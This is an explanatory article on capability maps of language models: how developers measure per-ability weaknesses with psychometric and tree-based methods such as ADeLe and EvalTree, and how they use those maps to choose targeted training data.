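# Capability maps of AI models and their use in choosing training data

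## What a capability map is and how it can steer training

A capability map is a list, table or tree of abilities with an AI model's measured score on each. Most maps describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn from very large collections of text and can attempt almost any task a person can put into words. Such a model may be good at contract law and poor at organic chemistry. A developer who knows that can collect chemistry problems, have another model write some, or give chemistry textbooks a larger share of the next round of training. These are all forms of targeted training, which uses data chosen or generated for particular abilities.

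Engineers long did this by hand, and researchers have since automated much of it, from drawing the map to choosing the data. Although it seems sensible to train a model on what it does badly, it is not obvious whether targeting measured gaps works better than spending the same effort on a broad mix of data, or how well a test still measures ability once people use its results to choose training data.

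### What an average leaves out

Developers usually report one number per benchmark, a benchmark being a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Take two models and an exam in three subjects, with invented scores in percent:

| | Law | Accounting | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 55 | 40 | 58.3 |
| Model B | 60 | 75 | 40 | 58.3 |

The two models have identical averages, but a law firm should prefer Model A and an accountant Model B. The models' developers would also look for different training data, since chemistry is the only large gap the two models share.

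Real scores are just as uneven. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, broke down a mathematics benchmark and found that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, got 75.1% right on combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry that needs trigonometry. Burnell et al. (2022), in *Not a Number*, used a contest for software agents to show that agents with the same average score can succeed and fail on very different tasks. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in the *Science* article *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, argued more generally that aggregate metrics limit what anyone can understand about a system.

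A model's weakness profile is the set of abilities on its map that score below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50, the profiles of both invented models contain only chemistry. At 65, Model A's profile also contains accounting, and Model B's also contains law. Zeng and colleagues let the user choose the threshold because weakness is relative.

Real maps are harder to draw than this one because someone has to decide what counts as a single ability. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, group test questions by four features: the information the model has to work from, the type of task, the operations that lead to the answer, and the form the answer must take. They call each group a capability slice. They argue that a whole benchmark is too coarse to guide a change in the data and that a single question is too noisy.

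The precision of a score also depends on the number of questions. A score of 40% on 25 questions has a standard error of about 10 points, so the true figure could well be 30% or 50%. With 400 questions, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026) describes profiles that include results on individual questions, uncertainty and coverage beside each domain score.

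### The cycle of testing and training

A language model goes through several stages of training, and a capability map can inform the choice of data for any of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict general text. Some developers then add a "mid-training" stage, in which the model keeps predicting text but from a more selective mix. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it according to the score of each attempt.

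*DataEnvGym* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) defines the cycle formally. In round *t*, an evaluator tests the current model, *m*ₜ, and reports its errors or weak skills as a state, *s*ₜ. A policy uses that report to make a plan, and a generator follows the plan to produce training data, *d*ₜ. Training gives the next model, *m*ₜ₊₁ = Train(*m*ₜ, *d*ₜ), which is tested in the next round. The teacher is the model that diagnoses weaknesses or writes data, and the student is the model that trains on the data. Examples written by a model are called synthetic data. For Model A, a teacher might find that most of the chemistry errors concern reaction rates and write 1,000 worked problems on that topic. The student would train on those problems and then take a new exam.

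The questions used to draw the map are called the profiling set. A careful developer measures improvement on a held-out test, kept separate from both the profiling set and the training data. This is partly because, among fifty abilities with 25 questions each, some of the lowest scores will be low by chance, and fresh questions would show "improvement" there without any training. A fair comparison therefore uses the held-out test both before and after training.

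*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into a cycle that AI agents run by themselves. In each of five rounds, an agent searches a public library of datasets, picks examples in mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science, fine-tunes a small model on them and reads the results. The agent sees the same set of tests in every round, while the reported scores come from other questions that it never sees.

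By contrast, *MM-DataLoop* (Peng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) used the same five benchmarks to guide the search for training data and to score the results. Its cycle, for a model that handles images as well as text, has six steps: observe, diagnose, plan, execute, verify and reflect. Over 34 candidate datasets, the best average score rose from 57.72 to 63.04. Some of that gain could be real ability and some could come from picking the best of 34 on the same tests that guided the search, and the design cannot separate the two. The average is also a poor summary, because MMBench alone gained 18.43 points, about seven tenths of the total rise, while two other benchmarks fell by half a point each.

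A map also goes out of date. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) trained a tool-using agent on synthetic tasks. After the first round, the agent was weakest on tasks with many "write" actions, which change something. The next round's data concentrated on these tasks, and the scores improved. The agent's main weakness was then tasks that required it to read a lot before deciding.

Error analysis is the manual predecessor of capability maps. Ng (2022) explains it in *Machine Learning Yearning* with a program that recognises cats. The engineer examines 100 pictures that the program got wrong and counts the causes in a spreadsheet, such as dogs, big cats and blurred images. If dogs account for 5% of the errors, handling them perfectly can raise the program's accuracy from 90% to 90.5% at most, which may not be worth a month's work. Ng calls this share a ceiling, and adds that priorities also depend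 on how much progress the engineer expects and how much work it will take. He advises splitting a large development set into an "Eyeball" part that people inspect and a "Blackbox" part that they do not, so that they can notice when they have begun to overfit the inspected part. Profiling sets are now kept separate from held-out test sets for the same reason.

### Why the lowest score is not always the best target

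A low score shows room for improvement but not how much of it a given amount of data will buy. What a developer wants to know is the expected gain per example, weighted by how much each ability matters and counting the effects on other abilities. If *w*ᵢ is the importance of ability *i*, and *g*ᵢⱼ is the expected change in ability *i* from 1,000 examples aimed at ability *j*, then the value of those examples is

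*V*ⱼ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *g*ᵢⱼ

Here are invented gains for Model A, in points. The last two columns give the value with equal weights and with weights of 0.1 for law, 0.2 for accounting and 0.7 for chemistry.

| 1,000 examples in | Law | Accounting | Chemistry | Value, equal weights | Value, chemistry first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Accounting | +1 | +4 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.9 |
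| Chemistry | 0 | −1 | +3 | 0.67 | 1.9 |

With equal weights, the developer should buy accounting examples, even though chemistry has the lowest score. A chemicals company would be right to buy chemistry examples instead. The developer should redo the calculation after each purchase, because the second thousand examples will usually produce a smaller gain than the first. Nobody knows the gains in advance, so the developer has to estimate them from small trial runs or guess.

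*Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) uses separate notation for the importance weights and the shares of the training data. The task sets how much each domain matters at test time, and the developer chooses how much of each domain goes into training. A very important subject may need little data if the model already handles it.

Training often improves some capabilities much more than others. In *Everything in Moderation*, Xu and Zheng (2026) fine-tuned a model on a balanced set of examples from five kinds of reasoning problem. Scores on constraint puzzles, the lowest at the start, rose from 3.6% to 20.0%, while scores on ciphers rose from 6.8% to 66.0%. In a separate test, they weighted the fine-tuning data towards domains that had received little earlier training. With a mild weighting, the average gain was 4.34 points, but none of the 60 gaps between domains narrowed by 5 points or more.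 With a stronger weighting, 12 gaps narrowed by at least that much, but the average gain fell to 2.26 points. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore have to choose between a more even model and one that is better on average.

In the agent-run cycle of Wang and colleagues, the strongest agent worked on the model Ministral-3-3B, whose weakest domain on the unseen questions was finance, at 17.6%. Finance gained 2.0 points, medicine 14.8 and code 12.6, while mathematics, the strongest domain at the start, lost 4.3. The agent decided how much data each domain received, so these figures don't cleanly measure gain per example. They do show that the entries in such a table can differ widely and that some are negative.

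Training in one domain can also do almost nothing for another. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning on logic problems brought a model to about 97% on a logic test, while reinforcement learning on mathematics or science left it near 30%, so closing that kind of gap in logic requires logic data.

Splitting the training examples equally among abilities isn't a safe default either. *Overcoming Prior Barriers* (2026) compared an equal split across five abilities with a split that adapted to the model. The adaptive split did better for both models, with either 5,000 or 10,000 examples.

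Sometimes a low score marks something that no model could learn. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021) reports experiments on image collections in which a tenth of the labels were random. The images with the highest loss, the usual measure of a model's error, were overwhelmingly mislabelled, and training on them worked much worse than training on randomly chosen images. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) therefore subtracts the loss of a second model, trained on separate data, and selects the images with the largest difference. A wrong label is as hard to predict for the second model as for the first, so the difference is small and the image is not selected. Similarly, a capability map can show a low score in chemistry because the test's answer key contains errors.

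### Three assumptions

Using a capability map to steer training makes sense only if three conditions hold, each of which can fail independently: the map is accurate, training on data aimed at a gap helps close it, and the test still measures the ability after its results have been used to guide training.

Li and colleagues at Baidu describe a capability map that suggested the wrong cause for a low score. After a further round of pretraining, a model's score on BBH, a benchmark of reasoning tasks, fell by 47% to 25.14. The model often gave the right answer but then kept writing, because a fault in the training code had removed the signal that teaches a model to stop. The drop looked like a loss of reasoning ability, but more reasoning data would not have fixed the fault. Repairing the code raised the score to 66.44 with no change in the data.

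The same team also found a gap that training did reduce. After training on examples matched to the combinations of operations it was weak at, their model solved eight of the 30 problems (26.67%) in each of two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 128 attempts at each problem. Before that, it had solved two (6.67%) in one year and none in the other.

When targeted data fails, the reason is often unclear because different problems can produce the same disappointing score. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) lists several possibilities: a wrong diagnosis, examples that do not exercise the intended skill, invalid examples that got past the filter, or a format that does not match the test. Success is also hard to credit to targeting unless untargeted data got as many tries. When Peng and colleagues compared eight guided datasets with sets of eight random ones, the guided search produced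 the best single result, but the random sets had higher averages.

The assumption about the test is perhaps the easiest to break without noticing. *AutoTrainess* (2026) gives an automated trainer written instructions that prioritize matching the benchmark's format over broad data and forbid leaking test questions into the training set. A trainer could follow both instructions and still raise the score mainly by teaching the student how to present its answers. According to Wang and colleagues, part of the 14.8-point gain in medicine came from this, because the untrained model often failed to end its answer with an option letter. Excluding the test questions from training does not prevent this, because the training data can still share their format.

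No single kind of study can test all of this. Statistical analysis of many models' scores can show whether there is anything to map beyond overall strength, but not whether training would change it. Diagnostic studies sort existing questions by ability, sometimes into automatically built trees, and can check a map against questions not used to build it. Search studies generate new questions to find failures that existing tests miss, but some of those questions may be bad. Experiments that give targeted and untargeted training the same amount of data can test whether gaps respond to targeting, though their results hold only for the models and budgets tested. Developers' own reports describe what companies say they do, but a new model usually differs from the last in too many ways to credit the data alone. For tests that have already guided training, the useful evidence comes from audits that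 compare the scores with results on new questions.

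## Statistical studies: do models differ by domain or mainly in overall strength?

A capability map divided by domain is useful only if it contains information that a single overall score does not. If a model's results in law, accounting and chemistry all followed from its overall strength, anyone who knew that strength could predict the results without testing each domain, and a "weak" domain would just be one with harder questions. At the opposite extreme, every benchmark would measure a separate, unrelated ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes this as the naive assumption behind many leaderboards. To find out where real models fall between these extremes, researchers have borrowed methods from psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities.

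### A formula for ability and difficulty

Item response theory relates the chance of a correct answer to the test-taker's ability and to two properties of the question:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. The function exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

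For a question with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2, a model with ability 0.5 has an exponent of −2 × (0.5 − 1) = 1, so its chance of success is 1/(1 + 2.718), or 27%. A model with ability 1.5 has a 73% chance. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the chances would be 44% and 56%, and the question would hardly separate the two models. Because models can guess on multiple-choice questions, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses a version with a third parameter, *c*, for the chance of guessing correctly: P = *c* + (1 − *c*)/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))). With four options (*c* = 0.25), the weaker model's chance rises from 27% to 45%.

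An analyst estimates all these values together from a table of many models' right and wrong answers. The formula also makes the strong assumption that, as long as *a* is positive, the model with the higher θ is more likely to answer any given question correctly, whether it concerns contract law or reaction rates.

To let models differ by domain, the analyst gives each of them several abilities. With two, the formula becomes

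P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ − *d*)))

where θ₁ might be mathematics and θ₂ chemistry, *a*₁ and *a*₂ measure how much the question draws on each, and *d* is its overall difficulty. Let one model have abilities (2, 0) and another (0, 2). On a question that draws equally on both subjects (*a*₁ = *a*₂ = 1, *d* = 1), each model has a 73% chance. On a pure chemistry question (*a*₁ = 0, *a*₂ = 1, *d* = 1), the first has a 27% chance and the second 73%. No single value of θ per model could describe both results.

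### How much one factor explains

Factor analysis is the usual way to find out how many abilities are needed to describe real models. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a few hidden variables, called factors, can summarize the many columns. A test's loading on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor. Variation that the factors don't explain is either specific to individual tests or noise. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) treats tasks as exam questions and models as test takers, but stresses that the analogy is mathematical, not cognitive. Principal component analysis is a similar method that does not separate out noise.

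Studies usually emphasize the share of variance that the first factor explains. If every pair among *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first principal component explains *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k* of the variance. For ten tests with correlations of 0.7, that is 73%. A large share therefore mostly means that scores rise and fall together. Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in people's test results in 1904 and proposed a general intelligence, *g*, to explain it. In people, the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

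Language models show the pattern more strongly. Krakauer analysed five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten benchmarks with scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers six domains of creative work, such as story writing. Kearns used 19 subtasks of the reasoning benchmark BBH.

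| Study | Models | Tests | Share explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% (of the variance that the tests share) |

Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed 591 models and found that one factor explained about 66% of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70%, and its comparison with random data supported up to three factors. The study therefore used a version of item response theory that gives each model three abilities.

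These percentages are not strictly comparable. Kearns's figure leaves out variance specific to a single subtask, and the first component's share tends to be larger when there are fewer tests. The results also depend on which models are sampled. Krakauer points out that later models are better than early ones at everything, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations whichever domains are tested. A developer usually cares about rivals of similar strength, among which overall strength varies less and domain differences account for a larger share of the variation.

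Even when a general factor explains most of the variance in scores, two models of equal overall strength can differ considerably on a particular test. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 20 points across models and the general factor explains 75% of the variance, the remaining 25% has a standard deviation of 10 points, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. Some of that remaining variation is noise, but the rest could still be large enough to matter to a customer.

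*DEPART* (2026) similarly divides the variance in scores on multilingual tests. Overall differences between models explained 66.7% of the variance in language understanding scores, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. The tendency of particular models to do better or worse in particular languages explained 7% to 9% of the variance in both language understanding and reasoning, with a standard deviation of about 4 to 5 points, and a capability map by language would mainly record this smaller variation.

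### What lies beneath the first factor

Studies disagree about what the smaller factors are. In Krakauer's data, the second component explained about 7% of the variance and separated school-level word problems and short programming tasks from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor on the leaderboards of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. After accounting for that factor, models that did unusually well on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, also tended to do unusually well on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The study attributes this link to accurate recall of knowledge.

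Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The first figure rests on eight models and the second on four, so the drop is weak evidence in favor of drawing maps. Four models can produce at most three components, and a single unusual model could change the result. Krakauer calls the findings provisional.

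Model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), accounts for about half of the variance in scores on the general factor (*R*² = 0.47). Kearns suspects that the factor is mostly a proxy for size, because larger models do better at nearly everything. But when Kearns removed the part of each subtask score that size could predict, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of the same size, those that do well on one subtask still tend to do well on others, perhaps because some developers have better data or methods.

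Kearns then built a model with an explicit term for size and found three factors instead of one dominant one. They explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. A version without the size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) once Kearns had corrected the percentage scores for guessing and converted them to a scale that stretches differences near the top and bottom. Changing the scale of measurement was therefore enough to turn one big factor into three, even without the size term. The new model also predicted scores on unseen subtasks with a lower average error than a method based on principal components, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64).

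The three factors also don't look much like domains. The first covers simple counting and parsing, the second logical deduction and recognizing sarcasm, and the third tasks that require keeping track of many steps. Each factor begins to rise at a larger model size than the one before. They could equally be levels of difficulty rather than kinds of ability, and if so, they would not help a developer decide which subject to buy data for.

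The number of factors changes again with other models and tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors among 29 models (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning), though according to Kearns their factor model fitted the data poorly. Such studies do not agree on which abilities to put on a map. They show, however, that a map should report overall strength first and then how far each ability departs from it, because otherwise most of its entries will repeat the same information.

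### ADeLe: rating the questions instead of comparing the models

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), a method that fixes the list of abilities in advance and can profile a model without data from other models. The method has four steps.

1. **Write rubrics.** Each of 18 rubrics describes levels of demand from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven concern general capabilities such as logical reasoning, five concern areas of knowledge, and two concern other sources of difficulty: how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. As a rule of thumb, each level up means that about a tenth as many people could answer. A classic puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved in her absence might rate 4 for modelling other minds and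 0 for quantitative reasoning.

2. **Rate the questions.** GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with a consensus among five human raters (0.86 on average, on an index where 0.7 counts as good). It also rated how hard each question is to guess, which gives 19 numbers per question.

3. **Fit a curve for each ability.** The researchers ran 15 models on the questions. For each scale and level, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher, and plotted the success rate against the level. The model's ability is the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. For knowledge of natural science, Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, comes out at 4.3.

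4. **Predict new answers.** For each model, the researchers trained a simple statistical predictor, a random forest, on the 19 ratings of each question and on whether the model had answered it correctly. Given the ratings of a new question, it estimates the model's chance of success.

The third step makes the score less dependent on the mix of questions. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% right on the questions behind its science curve. If someone copied the hardest of them 500 times, its average would fall below 40%, but the curve and the ability of 4.3 would not change.

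To judge the predictions, Zhou and colleagues use AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question that the model gets right than to one that it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They compared the predictor with a language model that they had fine-tuned to read each question and predict success, and with a predictor based on numerical summaries of the question's words. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the study, give these averages, which count stronger models more heavily:

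| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings rank questions no better than a fine-tuned model does, but their advantage grows as the questions become less familiar. The forum post *recent progress on the science of evaluations* calls their lead in AUROC on unfamiliar tasks marginal and finds their calibration, the match between predicted and actual success rates, more impressive. The average calibration error was 0.022 for the ratings and 0.075 for the fine-tuned model. Once the ratings existed, training the predictor took about four seconds per model on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor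 for the fine-tuned model.

GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.88 on familiar tasks, 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.83 on unfamiliar benchmarks. For o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, the AUROC on unfamiliar benchmarks was 0.71. Microsoft's *ADeLe* post reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This needs correcting because the figure matches GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not a percentage of correct predictions.

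These results are less direct evidence for domain maps than they may seem. The random forest uses the question ratings and the model's past answers, not the 18 ability scores. A high AUROC also doesn't show that models differ from one another, since every model might fail on the same hard questions. The AUROC of 0.5 that Zhou and colleagues note for average accuracy is inevitable, because average accuracy gives every question the same chance of success. A single difficulty rating would be a stronger baseline. In the preprint, six of the dimensions predict about as well as all 19, so a useful map may not need many abilities.

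The ability profiles give more direct evidence on whether models differ by domain. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on size. Reasoning models, including ones with only 7 billion parameters, did better on logic, quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information and modelling other minds, though only about 300 questions tested that last ability. A large ordinary model and a small reasoning model can therefore have clearly different profiles, plausibly because of how their developers built them. All 15 models are from early 2025 or before, and the question set has few good items at level 5 and above, so mapping the strongest models of late 2026 would require harder questions.

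### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A map can also mislead because its labels are wrong. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns explains the classic requirements that two tests of mathematics should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of, say, history (discriminant validity). If a mathematics test correlates equally with every other test, its scores are no evidence of a separate mathematical ability. The dominant first factor makes discriminant validity hard to achieve.

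Zhou and colleagues check the questions themselves. They count a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its questions have an average demand of at least 2 on that scale and a standard deviation of at least 1, so that they cover a range of levels. They count it as specific if the average demand on every unrelated scale is below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both sensitivity and specificity. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, depends mainly on finding the right details in a long text, so training on more medical textbooks might not improve a low score much.

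The same problem explains some results that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. All four are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. The two parts of OlymMATH differ mainly in how much reasoning they demand, while GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge. If a map had a single entry for "mathematical reasoning", the model's score would depend on which benchmarks were averaged.

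### Sending each question to the best model

Routing makes practical use of domain differences. A router is a program that sends each question to the model predicted to answer it best. A prompt-specific leaderboard helps people make the same choice by ranking the models separately for each question. If models differed only in overall strength, neither could lead to better answers than always using the strongest model. A router could still save money by sending easy questions to a cheaper model, so savings alone are not evidence that models differ by domain.

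Models A and B from the invented exam both average 58.3%. A perfect router would send law questions to A and accounting questions to B, and would average 65%. A router that chose the better model for 80% of these questions would average 62.3%, and one that chose at random would average 58.3%. If a third model scored 80% in law, 75% in accounting and 60% in chemistry, routing would gain nothing over using that model for every question.

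A fair test compares the router with the best single model, on questions that were not used to build the router. Choosing the better model for each question in hindsight can greatly exaggerate the gain. If two models each answer 60% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, at least one will be right on 84% of questions, even if a router could not predict from the questions which model to pick.

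Zhou and colleagues suggest using their predictors for routing, but they do not measure how much accuracy this would add over the best single model. Their profiles suggest that the gain would depend on which models are available. A router choosing between a large ordinary model and a small reasoning model could use the differences between their profiles. Someone who could use o1 for everything would have had less to gain, because o1 was the most accurate of the 15 models overall, at 84.3%.

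### Why correlations cannot choose the training data

Correlations across models do not show how training on particular data will affect each ability. If chemistry and law scores have a correlation of 0.9 across 100 models, the reason may be that larger models, trained on more text, are better at both. Another 1,000 chemistry problems might still do nothing for law, just as training on mathematics did almost nothing for logic in *When Domains Interact*. Kearns likewise warns that results drawn only from observed scores cannot establish causes.

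Psychologists have also argued about whether a general factor in people's test scores reflects one underlying capacity or arises because every test draws on an overlapping sample of many small skills. Krakauer notes that language models train on overlapping collections of internet text, which could by itself make their scores correlate. Developers also work towards the same well-known benchmarks. If they all use a similar mix of data, their models will have similar profiles, and domain differences will look small. A developer who tried a very different mix might still change a model's performance in one domain a great deal.

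Factor analysis also misses gaps that all models share. In a post about their method, the ADeLe Team point out that an ability which most models of a generation have, or which most of them lack, explains little of the variation between them and so does not appear as a factor. In the invented exam, the two chemistry scores are identical, so their variance is zero and a statistical study would miss the shared gap. Correlations may still be useful for a first guess that takes little compute, and some pretraining experiments use them to select text, but a training run is needed to find out whether the selected data raises the ability.

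## Diagnostic studies that sort existing test questions by ability

Once someone has sorted test questions by the ability each one requires, one model's answers are enough to reveal a gap that all models share. Few benchmarks come with detailed labels, and reading thousands of questions for every new test is tedious, so researchers have a language model write the labels. This takes little effort because it needs no new questions and no training. The hard part is deciding how finely to divide the questions.

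### Lists of categories

*QualEval* (Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5 read a benchmark a few questions at a time and propose categories, then shorten the combined list until 15 were left. It made one list of domains, such as sorting or list manipulation in a programming test, and one of sub-tasks, such as handling loops. The model then scored how relevant each category was to each question. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best allocation within fixed limits, used these scores to assign every question two domains and two sub-tasks. The limits kept each category's share of the questions within 10% of its estimated share of the benchmark, so that rare categories would not be left out. Three machine learning practitioners checked 100 questions and judged the domains correct 84% of the time and the sub-tasks 90%.

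A short list is easy to read, but its categories can be too broad to act on. In a set of Python problems, "mathematical/numerical operations" made up 29% of the domain labels. A developer who saw a low score there would not know which problems to buy.

Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, used much finer categories. They had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each question and name the skill used in each step at several levels of detail, from "perception" down to "treble clef recognition". For 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks, this produced 128,000 different skill names. Only 278 applied to at least 100 questions, so almost all were too rare to score reliably. Pooling the benchmarks helped, because a skill that is rare in one test may appear in others.

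GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall accuracies within 0.4% of each other, but they differed much more on some of the 278 larger groups, which Moayeri and colleagues call skill-slices. Gemini was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. Moayeri and colleagues also sent each question to the model that had done best on other questions requiring the same skills. This raised accuracy by up to 3.2% compared with using a single model for every question, which is fairly good evidence that some of the differences between these models were real. The ADeLe study did not compare routing with using a single model.

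### How EvalTree builds its tree

A tree removes the need to choose a single level of detail in advance. EvalTree, the method of Zeng and colleagues, builds its tree in four stages.

1. **Describe.** GPT-4o mini reads each question with its correct solution and writes a phrase that names the skill required, leaving out the details of the question.
2. **Embed.** An embedding model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
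3. **Cluster.** An algorithm called k-means sorts the phrases into groups around central points. EvalTree tries every number of groups from 2 to 10 and keeps the one with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer the members of a group are to each other than to the nearest other group. It then splits each group in the same way and stops when no split has a positive score.
4. **Name.** Working upwards from the single questions, GPT-4o mini reads the names of the groups below each node and writes a phrase that covers them all.

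The top node contains the whole benchmark, and each node further down contains a smaller and more specific set of questions. A model's score at a node is its average on the questions there. The four stages do not use the answers of the model under test, so a developer can build the tree once and use it for any number of models.

### Weak nodes and unlucky nodes

A node with a low score may just have had an unlucky draw of questions. EvalTree therefore runs a binomial test at each node. If a model's true accuracy were equal to the threshold τ, its chance of getting *k* or fewer of *n* questions right would be

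*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) τⁱ (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* questions out of *n*. By default, the node counts as low if *p* is below 0.05.

With a threshold of 50%, a model that gets 7 of 20 questions right has *p* ≈ 0.13, so the node does not count as low. A model that gets 14 of 40 right has the same accuracy, 35%, but *p* ≈ 0.04, so the node does count as low. A node with 20 questions counts as low only if the model scores 25% or less, while one with 400 questions counts at about 46% or less. The absence of a small node from the weakness profile is therefore little evidence that the model has the ability.

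EvalTree starts at the top of the tree and works down. It adds a node to the profile if the node has at least 5 questions and passes the test, and if every node directly below it with at least 20 questions also passes. Otherwise, it moves down a level. Suppose a model gets 36 of 100 algebra questions right: 24 of 40 on basic operations and 12 of 60 on abstract algebra. Its accuracy is significantly below 50% on algebra as a whole but not on basic operations, so the profile lists only abstract algebra. Once EvalTree has added a node, it skips everything below it so that the entries don't overlap.

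A tree can have hundreds of nodes, and when that many are tested, some will count as low by chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and so has no relative weaknesses. If its tree has 300 nodes with 40 questions each, the model will answer 14 or fewer correctly on about 12 nodes, and those nodes will count as low.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 by the number of tests. With 300 tests, a node of 40 questions would count as low only with 8 or fewer correct answers. That removes nearly all the false weaknesses, but it would also miss an ability with a true accuracy of 35% about 97% of the time. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge not correcting for multiple tests and suggest allowing for this when choosing the threshold. The rule about the nodes below removes some false weaknesses, but only where those nodes are large enough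 to count. Held-out questions are a better safeguard.

### Held-out questions and planted weaknesses

Zeng and colleagues built a tree from 4,000 questions of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and held out another 1,000 for testing. They used GPT-4o mini to identify which held-out questions required each ability in the weakness profile. They compared EvalTree with QualEval and with TextDiff, which prompts a language model to describe how 50 questions the student failed differ from 50 it solved. For the two mathematics models they tested, and in a comparison of two chatbots on real user requests, the weaknesses EvalTree found had the lowest held-out scores.

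Some of the weaknesses listed in the profiles were small. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, got 48.7% of the held-out mathematics questions right overall. Its listed weaknesses included polynomial equations with complex roots, where it scored 16.7%, and number systems, where it scored 46.5%.

Held-out scores can show that a listed weakness is real but not that the list is complete, because nobody knows all of a real model's weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues therefore simulated a model with ten weaknesses that they had written themselves. A question that required none of the weak abilities had a 70% chance of a correct answer. In the hardest-hit version, each weak ability that a question required cut that chance to a fifth: 14% with one and 2.8% with two. The researchers then compared the questions covered by each method's profile with those covered by the planted weaknesses. Precision measures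 how much of the profile was right, recall how much of the planted weakness it found, and F1 combines the two. With ten entries per profile, the results were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

QualEval missed almost none of the planted weaknesses because its categories were so broad, but about two thirds of what it flagged was not a planted weakness. EvalTree missed more but located them much more precisely. Finding 20 weaknesses on MATH cost about 20 times as much in model use with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and about 8 times as much with QualEval.

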